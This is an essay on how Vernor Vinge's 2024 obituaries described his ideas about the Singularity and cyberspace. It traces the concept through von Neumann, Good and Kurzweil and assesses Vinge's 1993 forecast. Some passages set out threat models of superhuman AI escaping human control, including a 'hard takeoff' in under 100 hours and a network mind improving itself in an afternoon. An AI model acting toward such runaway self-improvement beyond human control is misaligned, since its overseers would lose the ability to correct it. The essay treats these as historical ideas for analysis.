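# Vernor Vinge's 2024 obituaries and what he wrote about the Singularity and cyberspace

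## What the obituaries of March and April 2024 said

Vernor Vinge (1944–2024) was an American mathematician, computer scientist and science-fiction writer known mainly for two ideas. The first is the technological Singularity, the creation, through technology, of greater-than-human intelligence, after which people can no longer foresee events. The second is a computer network that people experience as a place, which Vinge described in his 1981 novella "True Names" and which the novelist William Gibson named "cyberspace" a year later. Vinge died of Parkinson's disease in La Jolla, California, on 20 March 2024, about sixteen months after the release of ChatGPT. Obituary writers called him the father of the Singularity, a writer who had warned of AI, and a man who had foreseen the internet.

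Vinge earned a bachelor's degree in mathematics at Michigan State University in 1966 and a doctorate in the subject at the University of California, San Diego, in 1971. He began teaching mathematics at San Diego State University in 1972 and moved to computer science after he started "playing with real computers", as he told Hafner (2001) for *A Scientist's Art*, a profile in The New York Times. Hafner mentions two of his academic papers, one on approximating functions with Faber polynomials and one called "Teaching FORTH on a VAX". Neither is about superhuman minds. He sold his first story in 1964, wrote mostly between semesters, and gave up teaching in 2000 to write full-time. The Encyclopedia of Science Fiction (2024) lists his five Hugo Awards, the top honour in science fiction: three for the novels *A Fire Upon the Deep* (1992), its prequel *A Deepness in the Sky* (1999) and the near-future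 comedy *Rainbows End* (2006), and two for the novellas "Fast Times at Fairmont High" (2001) and "The Cookie Monster" (2003).

For their larger claims about him the obituaries draw on very few texts. In order of publication they are:

- "True Names" (1981). Hackers who call themselves warlocks enter a worldwide network, the Other Plane, which they perceive as a fantasy landscape. They hide their legal names from the government and from one another. The government catches one of them, Mr. Slippery, and forces him to help stop a more dangerous warlock.
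- "First Word" (January 1983), an opinion column in the magazine *Omni*. Vinge, in *Miscellaneous nonfiction, and a bibliography*, a list on his university web page, called it "My first in-print fling at the Singularity."
- "The Coming Technological Singularity" (1993). Vinge (1993), in *The Coming Technological Singularity*, addressed a symposium that NASA's Lewis Research Center and the Ohio Aerospace Institute held on 30 and 31 March of that year. *Whole Earth Review* printed a slightly changed version the following winter.

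Vinge's own list continues well past 1993, with a 2007 talk for the Long Now Foundation titled "What If the Singularity Does NOT Happen?" and more talks from 2010, 2012 and 2013. The obituaries in the New York Times, Popular Science and the trade magazine Locus mentioned none of these talks. The Times did mention a radio interview from 2000, but a reader who knew Vinge only from these obituaries would suppose that he had finished thinking about the subject by then.

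### Who published what, and who copied whom

David Brin, a novelist and friend of Vinge's, announced the death in a Facebook tribute the same day, and the science-fiction news site File 770 reprinted a long passage from it. Brin calls Vinge "a titan in the literary genre" and dwells on his optimism, recalling that he would often ask, "What if we succeed?" The passage does not contain the words "Singularity", "cyberspace" or "artificial intelligence". The New York Times obituary, which Artdaily reprinted as *Vernor Vinge innovative science fiction novelist dies at 79*, quotes Brin's line that Vinge "enthralled millions with tales of plausible tomorrows". So do Popular Science's *Vernor Vinge, influential sci-fi author who warned of AI ‘Singularity,’ has died* and the notice from TheWrap, an entertainment news site.

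File 770 was itself the second source text. Its account of his career (the first sale in 1964, the "PhD (Math)" in 1971, the retirement "almost thirty years later") recurs word for word in Boing Boing's *Hard SF master Vernor Vinge dead at 79* (2024). Either Boing Boing copied File 770 or both copied an older biography. File 770 also wrote that people often credit "True Names" as the first story with "a fully fleshed-out concept of cyberspace". The Libertarian Futurist Society's *RIP Vernor Vinge [UPDATED]* names File 770 as its source for the death and has a similar sentence, but it omits "fully fleshed-out" and makes the much bigger claim that the novella was the first work of science fiction "to depict cyberspace".

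The word "father" came from a third text, a story on the technology news site Ars Technica headlined "Vernor Vinge, father of the tech singularity, has died at age 79". An automatic link notice under File 770's obituary shows that the Ars Technica story linked to that obituary, so the two accounts are not independent. Wired then republished the Ars Technica story under a new headline, and Slashdot and LessWrong, two discussion sites with many readers in computing and AI, picked it up. The Verge ran a short notice, later copied by FileHippo, that cites Ars Technica for the death and calls Vinge "creator of the concept of the technological singularity".

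Other outlets did more of their own reporting. The Times reporter spoke to James Frenkel, who had edited nearly all of Vinge's work since 1981, and heard from John Carroll, a colleague at San Diego State and the executor of the estate. Explaining Vinge's early retirement, Carroll said that Vinge liked teaching and the students liked him, but "Something had to give". The Guardian and the San Diego press also ran their own obituaries. Within science fiction, Locus published *Vernor Vinge (1944-2024)* (2024) and the Science Fiction and Fantasy Writers Association (SFWA) published *In Memoriam*. Friends also wrote tributes. In *Remembering Vernor Vinge*, the transhumanist philosopher Max More regretted not having pressed Vinge to arrange for cryonic preservation.

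Put side by side, the credits for the Singularity differ in strength, running from paternity down to publicity.

| Outlet | Credit for the Singularity |
|---|---|
| Ars Technica | "father of the tech singularity" |
| The Verge, in FileHippo's copy | "creator of the concept" |
| Locus | "noted for introducing" the concept |
| SFWA | "credited for introducing" it |
| Popular Science | "one of the first prominent thinkers to conceptualize" it |
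| The Encyclopedia of Science Fiction | "prophet of the Singularity" |
| TheWrap | "popularized the idea" |
| More | "popularized the idea" |

In its photo caption, Popular Science called Vinge one of the first "to popularize" the Singularity, but its opening sentence called him one of the first to conceive of it. The Times wrote only that he had "hypothesized that artificial intelligence would outstrip human intelligence".

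The Times and Popular Science both quote the *Omni* column's comparison with "the knotted space-time at the center of a black hole" and the opening of the 1993 abstract. Two reporters could easily have found these lines independently, since they are the first that anyone looking up Vinge on the Singularity finds. The Brin sentence and the File 770 career paragraph are much better evidence of a common source.

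### Slips

Some of the errors are small. Boing Boing called Vinge a "Triple Hugo Award-winning author", which is right for his novels but leaves out the two novellas that also won. Popular Science wrongly added an apostrophe to *Rainbows End*. The Times, in Artdaily's reprint, put the award years after the book titles, so *A Fire Upon the Deep* seems to date from 1993 and *A Deepness in the Sky* from 2000.

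Ars Technica implied that Vinge's doctorate was in computer science. It was in mathematics, but the mistake is easy to make. Hafner had called him "a computer scientist" in her first sentence and explained only much later that he had trained as a mathematician. In 1993, when he was already teaching networks and operating systems, his symposium paper still listed his address as the Department of Mathematical Sciences.

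A wrong date in Locus matters more, because it affects the record of who thought of what and when. Locus wrote that the 1993 paper "introduced the concept" of the Singularity, but it appeared ten years after the *Omni* column that Vinge himself listed as his first attempt in print. The Verge's notice also mentions only the 1993 essay. Locus refers readers to the entry *Vinge, Vernor* in The Encyclopedia of Science Fiction, which says the 1993 paper put forward "the influential concept" and may be the source of the error. The Times and Popular Science both traced the idea to 1983. An Elon University collection of early predictions about the internet dates "True Names" to 1983, two years late.

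### Prophet before and after

The press already treated Vinge as a prophet in the 1990s, well before his death in 2024 during an AI boom. In 1995 Wired printed an interview with him by its executive editor. Kelly (1995), *Singular Visionary*, introduced the novella "True Names" as a landmark and reported that many veterans of the net credited it with shaping their ideas about policy. According to the standfirst, Vinge believed that machines were "about to rule the human race". Four years later Salon (1999) presented him as the author whose classics "predicted the Internet" and called the novella "eerily prescient". Both pieces use the phrase "Three years before William Gibson" and then mention *Neuromancer*, Gibson's novel of 1984. The Times obituary made the same three-year comparison in 2024.

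Hafner went furthest in presenting Vinge as a prophet. The caption under his photograph read "The novelist as seer", and of the online world in "True Names" she wrote, "In retrospect, it was prophetic." She also reported that Global Business Network, a corporate-planning consultancy, used Vinge to help companies imagine their futures. Its co-founder Lawrence Wilkinson credited him with helping to turn round at least two well-known technology firms. The Times obituary drew on Hafner's article but softened the claim slightly, saying that the book "seemed" prophetic. *Venor Vinge profiled in NY Times*, a note on Hafner's piece from the Foresight Institute, which promotes nanotechnology, was labelled "the proficient-prognosticators dept."

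The stronger claim, that Vinge invented the Singularity, also predates the obituaries. A *Strange Horizons* review of *Rainbows End* said he was best known for three things: "his creation of The Singularity", "True Names" and how slowly he wrote. In May, *Science Fictional musings, a roundup and some preens!* (Brin, 2024) described a "prophetic author" who had foreseen the internet, AI and the Singularity "by decades", using vocabulary that journalists had settled on long before.

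The predictions that writers emphasized did change. Kelly and Salon valued Vinge mainly for foreseeing the network, and Kelly's opening questions about "True Names" concern privacy, anonymity and multiple identities. Hafner gave the Singularity several paragraphs, but treated it as a preoccupation, which Vinge himself called "my usual shtick". By 2024 the Singularity was in the headlines. Popular Science led with the writer who "warned of AI 'Singularity'", though "warned" fits poorly with Brin's praise of his optimism, and judged that his visions had "arguably borne out almost to the exact year". The Times wrote that the prediction had not come true, but that AI had advanced far enough for some people to fear that it would replace them.

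The change is visible even in what writers quoted from a single essay. Marvin Minsky, a founder of AI research, wrote an afterword to "True Names" in the 1980s. In a 2001 newspaper article, Hafner quoted his remark that the story is about "how we cope with things we don't understand". In 2024, The Engines of Our Ingenuity, a University of Houston radio series, drew on the same afterword for Minsky's fear of programs written "to make themselves grow increasingly powerful".

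Some obituaries also linked Vinge to leaders of the AI boom. Wired's version of the Ars Technica story traced his influence through Ray Kurzweil, the inventor who wrote best-selling books on the Singularity, to OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT. Popular Science wrote that the leaders of the AI industry are "openly indebted to his work", but named none of them. In *RIP Vernor Vinge*, Liptak quoted the literary scholar Gerry Canavan, who said the idea of a world transformed by technology has "tremendous currency among tech capitalists" such as Kurzweil, Peter Thiel and Elon Musk. Canavan's claim is the most careful of the three, but it doesn't show that Vinge influenced these men. Investors may believe a Singularity is near without having got the idea from Vinge or read his work.

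John Scalzi, another novelist, made nearly the same point as a compliment. In a blog post that Popular Science quoted, he wrote that the idea is now so common that "it doesn't feel like it has a progenitor". Vinge had never pressed a claim to be its progenitor. He told Hafner that the Singularity had occurred to him from watching computers and not from "some great research insight", and she found that he was careful to credit others and insisted that much of his work was derivative. Among the tributes, Flogging Babel's *Vernor Vinge Has Left The Galaxy* (2024), by the novelist Michael Swanwick, stands out for mentioning the mathematician John von Neumann, who had died in 1957, when discussing what Vinge would probably be best remembered for.

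## Who originated the Singularity, and how Vinge's version differs from Kurzweil's

When writers call Vinge the father of the Singularity, or say he coined it, they may mean that he chose the word, that he had the idea, or that he made it famous. He has a strong claim to the word in its present sense. The idea developed in stages, and Vinge named two of the people who had reached parts of it before him. He shares credit for making it famous with Ray Kurzweil, whose 2005 book gave the word a different meaning.

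### The word

Vinge said in a 2001 interview with Locus that he first spoke of a "technological singularity" in 1982. The thought came to him on a scientific panel, he said in the interview, which the Historical Dictionary of Science Fiction's entry *Singularity* quotes, and it drew on ideas that he and others had already been discussing. In 2008 he told David Orban, a technology entrepreneur, that the panel was part of an AI conference at Carnegie Mellon University. The Guardian's obituary therefore had good reason to say he coined the term at a 1982 meeting on AI, although the evidence is Vinge's own memory some twenty years later.

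Ars Technica dated the word to 1983, the year of the *Omni* column and of the earliest printed use the dictionary's contributors have found. Danaylov (2012), in *When Vernor Vinge Coined the Technological Singularity*, reproduced the magazine page and also treated it as the word's first appearance in its modern sense. Readers whose tributes dated the word to the 1993 essay were ten years too late.

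Vinge took the word "singularity" from mathematics and physics. In his notes for a talk at the Accelerating Change conference, Vinge (2005) explained that a singularity in mathematics is a place where some regular property breaks down, "not necessarily a place where anything becomes infinite". In physics, it is a place where the rules change so profoundly that an observer can know less about what lies beyond. He also offered a third definition, the "apocalyptic endpoint of radical optimism", with a smiley.

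### Von Neumann and Good

Vinge was not the first to apply the word "singularity" to human history. The mathematician Stanislaw Ulam recalled a conversation with his friend John von Neumann in *John von Neumann 1903-1957* (Ulam, 1958), a memoir for the American Mathematical Society. The conversation centred on "the ever accelerating progress of technology" and on changes in the way people live. These seemed to be approaching "some essential singularity in the history of the race", after which human affairs could not continue as before.

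That sentence is the only evidence that von Neumann originated the idea. It doesn't mention thinking machines, and it comes just after Ulam describes von Neumann's worry that people might one day stop caring about abstract science. Ulam doesn't date the conversation, and he reports it in his own words, so the phrase "essential singularity" could be his rather than von Neumann's. Later writers have been less careful. The Long Now Foundation's *The Singularity*, summarizing a 2004 lecture by the novelist Bruce Sterling, puts a much looser sentence about change "beyond social control or even comprehension" in quotation marks, as if von Neumann had said it to Ulam.

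"Essential singularity" is a technical term from complex analysis that both men knew well. It means an isolated point near which a function neither approaches a value nor simply grows without limit. In any region around the point, however small, the function comes arbitrarily close to every complex number. As a metaphor, it fits a future into which nobody can extend present trends much better than it fits a curve rising to infinity. Ulam probably meant it in this sense, because a page later he compares von Neumann's way of forecasting politics to "analytic continuation", the technique of extending a function beyond the region where it is first known.

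In Noahpinion's *Go read some Vernor Vinge*, a tribute written the day after Vinge's death, the economics blogger Noah Smith named von Neumann as the first to imagine thinking machines that quickly build better versions of themselves. Ulam's sentence doesn't support this. Von Neumann did argue, in lectures on automata in the late 1940s, that a sufficiently complicated machine could build one more complicated than itself, and Smith may have had that in mind. But it was the British statistician I. J. Good who made the argument about intelligence that Smith describes.

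Irving John Good had the idea of an intelligence explosion by 1959. In a report that year, he wrote that people could put a good enough machine to work on designing a better one, and that "At this point an 'explosion' will clearly occur" (passage reprinted in Stafforini, *Irving John Good*). The better-known version is in Good's *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), which defines an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses every intellectual activity of even the cleverest person. Since designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design better machines, which could do the same in turn, and the resulting "intelligence explosion" would leave human intellect far behind. Good thought it more probable than not that someone would build an ultraintelligent machine in the twentieth century.

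Good's argument depends on one machine that is better than people at designing machines, and it doesn't require technology as a whole to be speeding up. Von Neumann's remark, as Ulam reports it, describes accelerating technology but doesn't mention such a machine.

### What Vinge added

In a column of about 900 words in the January 1983 issue of *Omni*, Vinge wrote, "We will soon create intelligences greater than our own." After that, he wrote, the world would "pass far beyond our understanding". His immediate problem was how to write fiction about the future. If the Singularity is coming, nobody can realistically extrapolate to an interstellar future, and a writer who sets a story more than a century ahead has to put a nuclear war in between, to delay progress enough that the world stays intelligible.

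SFWA described the column as suggesting "a point of no return", after which people could not turn back from the decisions of the intelligences they had created. That description is about control, so it fits Vinge's 1993 essay better than the *Omni* passage, which is about understanding. In the essay, he wrote of "an exponential runaway beyond any hope of control".

Vinge also credited his predecessors in the essay, quoting Ulam's sentence and Good's definition. He thought von Neumann had meant "normal progress" rather than superhuman minds, whereas he wrote, "For me, the superhumanity is the essence of the Singularity." Good, in his view, had "captured the essence of the runaway" but had not followed it to its most disturbing consequences. Good called the machine the last invention that people need ever make, provided that it was docile enough to tell them how to control it. Vinge replied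 that such a machine would not be humankind's tool, any more than people are the tools of rabbits.

Vinge differed from von Neumann about cause and effect. He used the steady improvement of computer hardware to estimate when superhuman minds would arrive, but he did not expect technology to keep accelerating without them. If nobody created greater-than-human intelligence, he wrote, hardware would level off too, because people could not automate the increasingly complex work of designing it. The result would look like a golden age, with "a glut of technical riches, never properly absorbed", but it would also be the end of progress. He credited this picture to the biologist Gunther Stent, who had published it in 1969. In 2008 he told Orban that without things smarter than humans, von Neumann's vision of progress too fast to understand "probably isn't going to happen".

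Vinge's reason for calling the future unknowable also differs from von Neumann's. In Ulam's sentence, the reason is the pace of change. In the Locus interview, Vinge's reason was that "the creative impetus would not be from us". Given time, people might catch up with a fast sequence of human inventions, but extra time would not help them understand something their minds are incapable of grasping. In *What If the Singularity Does NOT Happen*, Vinge (2007) wrote that later events would be as unimaginable to people as opera is to a flatworm.

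Vinge also distinguished two kinds of superhuman intelligence. He called a mind like a human one, only much faster, "weak superhumanity". He thought "strong superhumanity", a difference in kind, was the better guide to the world after the Singularity. To illustrate the difference, he asked whether a dog's mind run at very high speed would gain any human insight from a thousand years of dog life.

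### Four routes, only one of them through AI

Vinge listed four ways in which technology might produce greater-than-human intelligence:

- Researchers build computers that are "awake" and superhumanly intelligent.
- Large computer networks, together with their users, "wake up" as a superhuman entity.
- Interfaces between people and computers become so intimate that one may reasonably call the users superhuman.
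- Biologists find ways to improve the natural human intellect.

Progress on the first three depends largely on better hardware, while the biological route could in principle go ahead without it. Vinge called the work on networks and interfaces intelligence amplification, or IA, and judged it "a much easier road" to superhumanity than pure AI. Good had written that designing an ultraintelligent machine would first require understanding more about the human brain or human thought. Vinge took the same difficulty as a reason to start from people, in whom evolution has already solved the hardest problems. He thought that building on what people already are should be easier than first working out what that is and then making machines that are all of it.

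Vinge's examples were modest. In 1993 he reckoned that a person with a PhD and a good workstation could probably get full marks on any written intelligence test. He wanted chess tournaments to admit teams of humans and computers, and researchers to develop interfaces that did not tie people to a desk. He thought the internet was moving fastest of all the projects on his list, and that it might "run us into the Singularity before anything else". System administrators already depended on the "group mind" of Usenet's discussion groups to keep their machines running. He did not want AI research cut, since he expected it and research on combining humans with computers to help each other.

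Vinge had also long been interested in intelligence amplification (IA). The hero of his story "Bookworm, Run!" (1966) is a chimpanzee whose intelligence experimenters have raised to a human level. He credited a predecessor here too, Poul Anderson's "Kings Who Die" (1962), the earliest story he knew of in which linking a brain to a computer amplifies intelligence.

Obituaries that described the Singularity only as AI overtaking people, as the New York Times's did, therefore left out three of Vinge's four routes to it, including the ones he thought easiest. The omission is understandable, since AI was getting most of the attention in 2024, but it reduces his broad claim about minds to a forecast about AI.

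### Kurzweil's Singularity

Kurzweil (2005), in *The Singularity Is Near*, defined the Singularity as "a future period" in which technology changes so rapidly, and with such deep effects, "that human life will be irreversibly transformed". This is much closer to the remark that Ulam reported than to Vinge's definition. Kurzweil attributes the change to what he calls the law of accelerating returns, which holds that information technology improves exponentially and at a predictable rate. MIT Libraries' *Year 145* (2011), a short notice of the book, quotes his estimate that at this rate the twenty-first century will bring roughly twenty thousand years of progress rather than a hundred.

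Kurzweil also predicts superhuman intelligence, but he dates the Singularity by the amount of computing power rather than by when that intelligence first arrives. He expected machines to reach human level by 2029 and set the Singularity at 2045. He estimates that one human brain performs about 10¹⁶ calculations per second, so ten billion brains perform about 10²⁶. By the mid-2040s, he projects, a thousand dollars will buy that much computing power. At that price, if the world spent a trillion dollars a year on computing, the machine intelligence created in one year would be a billion times as powerful as all human intelligence today.

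AI Impacts' *Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near* objects that nothing in the book explains why the transformation should wait for the figure of a billion, when the events Kurzweil predicts for the early 2030s ought to be disruptive enough. This is a good objection, and Vinge's definition avoids it. He defined the Singularity as the appearance of greater-than-human intelligence, which he expected soon after machines matched people. According to publicity on the website for Kurzweil's 2024 sequel, *The Singularity Is Nearer*, AI will pass human levels by the end of the decade and people will enhance their own intelligence a millionfold by 2045. By Vinge's definition, that timetable puts the Singularity at the end of the 2020s, within the 2005 to 2030 window he gave in 1993. Kurzweil's own Singularity comes about fifteen years later, so the two men could expect the same events and still differ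 over which one to call the Singularity.

Kurzweil's arithmetic also doesn't address Vinge's point about the dog. Counting calculations per second measures how much thinking a machine can do, but is little help in judging whether it can think thoughts that no person could. Kurzweil discusses the quality of machine minds elsewhere in the book, where he argues that scientists will learn the brain's methods by scanning it, but he bases the date of 2045 on the amount of computation.

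They also disagreed about how much anyone could foresee. Kurzweil granted that it is hard to see past the Singularity, but thought that people can think abstractly enough to say meaningful things about life after it, and he wrote a long book doing so. Vinge told Orban that he was probably more strongly on the side of "not being able to see beyond than most people".

Vinge heard the counter-argument on the day he first used the word "singularity". Hans Moravec, a roboticist he met at the 1982 conference, agreed with everything except that word. Moravec said the change would be smooth and quite intelligible to anyone taking part, and added, "I intend to ride that curve". Vinge conceded that if people grow smarter along the way, the claim that greater minds are beyond human understanding may be right but moot. His 2007 definition allows for this, since it covers technology with which people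 can "create (or become)" creatures who surpass humans. Kurzweil expects human minds to merge with AI, which puts him in the same position as Moravec. Vinge and Kurzweil therefore come closest on intelligence amplification (IA), which the obituaries left out.

### Soft and hard takeoff

Vinge himself distinguished the two versions by speed. In the 2005 talk, he defined a soft takeoff as a transition that takes years, perhaps with a beginning and an end that people could argue about. A hard takeoff would take a very short time, "perhaps less than 100 hours", and would give no obvious warning. He listed Kurzweil's new book under soft takeoff, along with Moravec's *Robot* and Charles Stross's novel *Accelerando*. His example of a hard takeoff was Greg Bear's story "Blood Music".

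Vinge saw "many reasons to be hopeful" about a soft takeoff, and again named Kurzweil and Moravec as the people to read on it. He called a hard takeoff "a Very Bad Thing". He thought it would be more like a natural disaster than a social change, and might begin as the side effect of an innocent experiment, as a marketing coup or at the climax of an arms race.

Vinge told Orban that most of his friends thought such a fast change terribly unlikely, but he found it plausible by analogy. Animals take many generations to adapt to new prey by natural selection, whereas Stone Age humans learned new ways to hunt within a lifetime, which must have seemed impossibly quick to the animals. Something smarter than humans might have a similar advantage over people. He also mentioned the Slammer worm, malicious software that, as he remembered it, had reached nearly every vulnerable machine in the world within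 about twenty minutes. A superhuman intelligence that arose on a network might improve itself in an afternoon.

The argument from animals shows that a smarter species can outpace a slower one, but not that the gap between people and their successors would be as wide as the gap between animals and people, or that new minds could get the hardware and run the experiments they needed in a hundred hours. Vinge claimed only that a hard takeoff was imaginable and worth fearing.

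Vinge recommended IA. Thousands of researchers were already working on it, many without thinking about the Singularity, and he thought it might let people keep up as events approached the runaway. He admitted that IA might not slow the transition, but said it could allow "some thoughtful consideration and control". He had been less firm in 1993, when he had hoped to find that IA was clearly safer but ended up sure only that people should consider it. He still took seriously an objection from his friend Mike Gannis, who said that humans carry "millions of years of bloody baggage" and that a machine designed from scratch might be much less destructive than an amplified person. Vinge responded by proposing to encourage public research and spread the benefits to as many people as possible.

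### How the two meanings ran together

The obituaries mostly distinguished Vinge from Kurzweil, but there was confusion in how they defined the Singularity. Ars Technica correctly named Kurzweil as someone Vinge had influenced. The Guardian dated the word correctly but explained the Singularity in terms of accelerating AI, which combines the acceleration Kurzweil builds on with AI, one of Vinge's four routes to a superhuman mind. In Vinge's account, a superhuman mind arrives first, by any route, and the great acceleration follows from it.

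This mixture is older than Kurzweil's book. The Historical Dictionary of Science Fiction quotes a 1989 story by Marc Stiegler in which a character explains the Singularity, "as envisioned by Vernor and Vinge", as a time when technology changes so fast that the effort to keep up overwhelms people. Stiegler treated Vinge as two people and left out the superhuman minds. A 2011 New Yorker article makes the opposite mistake, presenting the Singularity as Kurzweil's term for the moment when AI becomes as strong as human intelligence. Kelly, who had interviewed Vinge for Wired in 1995, later attributed a single view to "Vernor Vinge and Ray Kurzweil" and added that the event was due no later than 2045. That date is Kurzweil's, whereas Vinge had said he would be surprised if the Singularity came after 2030.

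Kurzweil's own websites helped to spread Vinge's work but presented it slightly inaccurately. One reprints the 1993 essay as *What is the Singularity?*, under a note on the author that describes him as arguing that "superhuman artificial intelligence" will end the human era, although the essay lists four routes to superhuman intelligence a few lines later. Another site, KurzweilAI, carried Vinge's 2007 talk, in which he imagines puzzled nerds in old people's homes asking where the Singularity has got to. The scene is set in 2040 on Vinge's own page, ten years after his deadline, but in 2045 in KurzweilAI's introduction.

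Michael Swanwick's tribute in Flogging Babel is more exact than most of the obituaries. He credited Vinge with taking von Neumann's "then-obscure idea" and making it "a household word", which separates having an idea from making it famous. "Obscure" is a fair description of one sentence in a mathematical society's bulletin. But Swanwick treats the two men's ideas as one, and Vinge told Locus that von Neumann's notion was "not quite the same thing". "Household word" also gives Vinge slightly too much credit. The dictionary's examples from the 1990s come from science-fiction writers, a science-fiction magazine, and Damien Broderick's book *The Spike* (1997), which introduces a "technological singularity" with the words "as it's been termed". When the New Yorker explained the word to general readers in 2011, it named Kurzweil.

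## Whether the 1993 forecast came true and whether it warned of AI risk

Two of the 2024 obituaries quoted the same sentence from Vinge's NASA essay and reached opposite conclusions about it: "Within thirty years, we will have the technological means to create superhuman intelligence." The New York Times, in Artdaily's reprint, wrote that the prediction "has not come true", while Popular Science wrote that Vinge's visions had "arguably borne out almost to the exact year".

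Both took the sentence from the abstract, and neither mentioned that Vinge gave more exact dates in the body of the essay. The writer Charles Platt had pointed out to him that AI enthusiasts had been making such claims for thirty years. Vinge therefore named the years so that nobody could keep moving the deadline, writing "I'll be surprised if this event occurs before 2005 or after 2030." As of December 2026, four years of that period remain.

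Other readers have dropped the 2030 date too. *Deep Dive* (2023), a LessWrong post, took the forecast to mean "around 2023", although it also quoted the longer window. A commenter replied that "during the next 30 years" is not the same as "in about 30 years". Boys Who Cried AI, an anonymous online archive of failed predictions, gives 2023 as the due date and marks the forecast closed and incorrect. *What the Singularity Actually Means* (Magnus, 2026), a blog post with AI-written prose, says the thirty-year window "has basically closed". By contrast, ArtsJournal's *When Technology Is Smarter Than We Are* quotes an article that gives the date as 2030.

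### Four claims with different deadlines

Vinge made four separate claims in the essay, and they don't all fall due at once:

- By 2023, people will have the technological means to create superhuman intelligence.
- Between 2005 and 2030, greater-than-human intelligence will actually appear, by one of his four routes.
- That intelligence will then drive progress much faster and create still more intelligent entities, "on a still-shorter time scale".
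- "Shortly after", the human era will end.

Vinge also wrote in the body of the essay that the creation itself would occur within thirty years, but he gave the 2005 to 2030 window directly afterward to be more specific. "I'll be surprised" is a statement about odds, which leaves some chance of a later date or of no Singularity at all.

In his 1995 Wired interview, which Elon University excerpts, Vinge said that machines smarter than any human would be "the end of the human era", and that the closest analogy was the rise of the human race within the animal kingdom. Animals survived that event, but their actions no longer mattered most. The phrase is easy to misread as a prediction of extinction, but people still being alive in 2031 won't alone refute him.

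### The hardware trend and the software caveat

Vinge based his dates largely on the steady improvement of computer hardware. This meant estimating how far computers fell short of the human brain and extending the trend until the gap closed, but nobody knew how powerful the brain is. At a workshop that the supercomputer maker Thinking Machines Corporation held in August 1992, a minority thought the largest computers were within a factor of a thousand of the brain's power. Most participants agreed with Hans Moravec that computers would match the brain in ten to forty years, or between 2002 and 2032, which is nearly the same as Vinge's window. Another minority suspected that single neurons compute far more than most people believed, in which case the machines of 1992 might be ten billion times too weak.

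If hardware doubles in power every eighteen months, a thousandfold improvement takes ten doublings, or fifteen years, and would have arrived in about 2007. A ten-billionfold improvement takes about thirty-three doublings and would arrive in the early 2040s. Each factor of ten in the estimate of the brain's power therefore moves the date by only about five years if the trend continues. Vinge thought the trend might not continue. He wrote that if matching the brain required the larger improvement, "we might never see a Singularity", because hardware would stop improving before it caught up.

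In a February 1995 lecture, reported in Broderick's *Excerpts from The Spike* (2001), Vinge answered the usual objection that exponential growth never lasts. He granted that every individual technology levels off, but said a long trend is usually "a superposition of saturating curves", with a new technology taking over as an old one slows. He expected the computing trend to last another three decades. He also mentioned, with a smile, that some of his fans had already picked a day for the Singularity, 13 May 2014.

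Vinge thought machine intelligence required powerful hardware, but that hardware alone was not enough. He expected developing the software to involve "lots of false starts and experimentation", so self-aware machines would arrive only after hardware was substantially more powerful than the brain. In a 2000 radio interview quoted by the Times, he said that computers would become as intellectually powerful as humans "assuming someone can program them".

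By 2003 Vinge thought this was the strongest argument against the Singularity. In notes he added to the essay that year (Vinge, 2013, *Technological Singularity*), he proposed a half-joking "Murphy's Counterpoint to Moore's Law". He claimed, without offering data, that the maximum possible effectiveness of a software system grows in proportion to the logarithm of the effectiveness of its hardware. The logarithm of a quantity that keeps doubling rises by the same amount at each doubling. If the Counterpoint were true, exponential progress in hardware would therefore bring only slow, steady progress in software, and no runaway would follow.

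He thought the way around the problem might be to stop designing software piece by piece and copy biology, by "teaching" machines or growing them as embryos grow. He named this and the fate of large software projects as the two trends most worth watching. Vinge (2005), in *Talk for USENIX'05, April 2005*, told an audience of computing professionals that hardware might at last be good enough for neural networks, and listed "Programming as an exercise in training/teaching" among the methods to come. He said such software would waste far more computing power than the worst programmers of 2005 did, and he wondered about trusting it with people's lives. Today's large language models are neural networks that companies train on huge amounts of data, using a great deal of computing power. This forecast about method has held up well, but neither the Times nor Popular Science mentioned it.

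### What failure would have looked like

Vinge also described what would show that he was wrong. In 1993 the sign was hardware beginning to level off in the early 2000s. In his 2007 talk for the Long Now Foundation, he described a failure that would start with software. In that scenario, ever larger software projects fail, some so badly that "no amount of money can disguise the failure". Customers then see no reason to buy more powerful computers that nobody can use properly, so manufacturers slow down, even though no physical limit stops them. Materials research also stagnates, partly because it depends on new generations of computers. He called this period the "Age of Failed Dreams".

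He then sketched three futures without a Singularity. In one, the nuclear standoff of the Cold War returns and ends in a general war. In another, a golden age, population falls peacefully and everyone reaches a high standard of living. In the last, which he called the "Wheel of Time", civilization collapses and recovers repeatedly. He found the Wheel of Time much more plausible than the golden age, and recommended self-sufficient settlements off the Earth as the best hope for long-term survival.

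Such exercises were meant to avoid betting on one outcome. "Don't buy a single grand projection", Vinge had told the USENIX audience, before presenting the Singularity as one of four scenarios. He still thought it the most likely of the scenarios that were not disasters, and he didn't move the date. In 2003 he called the 2005 to 2030 range "reasonable". Gizmodo's *Vernor Vinge's Latest Ideas About the Singularity in IEEE Spectrum* reported in 2008 that he had listed five ways it could happen by 2030. In *The Technological Singularity*, a talk at a July 2010 conference on applications of AI, Vinge (2010) said that friends now asked him, "So Vernor, are we on schedule?" He answered that he still expected the Singularity within the same window. Seventeen of the thirty-seven years had passed by then, which made the claim bolder than it had been in 1993.

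### The score in December 2026

The claim about technological means is the hardest to judge, because nobody can be sure that people have the means to do something until somebody does it. OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, thirty years to the month after the NASA symposium, so Popular Science was understandably impressed. Vinge's claim will prove right if developers reach superhuman intelligence by scaling up and refining the methods of 2023, and wrong if they need another invention as important as those methods.

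Half of the claim about the event has come true, since no superhuman intelligence appeared before 2005. This was not a trivial prediction, because I. J. Good had thought such an intelligence more likely than not by 2000. Whether the other half comes true depends on what counts as superhuman. In the 2010 talk, as in 2007, Vinge set a high standard, requiring creatures who surpass humans "in every intellectual and creative dimension".

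Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, said in July 2026 that "We are now, like, in the singularity". Riemer and Peter (2026), in *Sam Altman says we're 'in the singularity' with AI*, tested this claim against Vinge's 1993 essay and rejected it. One reason they give is that human and machine intelligence can't be ranked on a single scale, so asking which is greater makes no sense. This objection applies to definitions of the Singularity that use one overall score, but not to Vinge's later definition, which requires machines to surpass humans on every dimension separately. Riemer and Peter also say that AI outperforms nearly everyone at tasks such as drafting a contract or writing code, but is still hopeless at others that any child can do. If so, the Singularity has not happened yet by Vinge's later definition.

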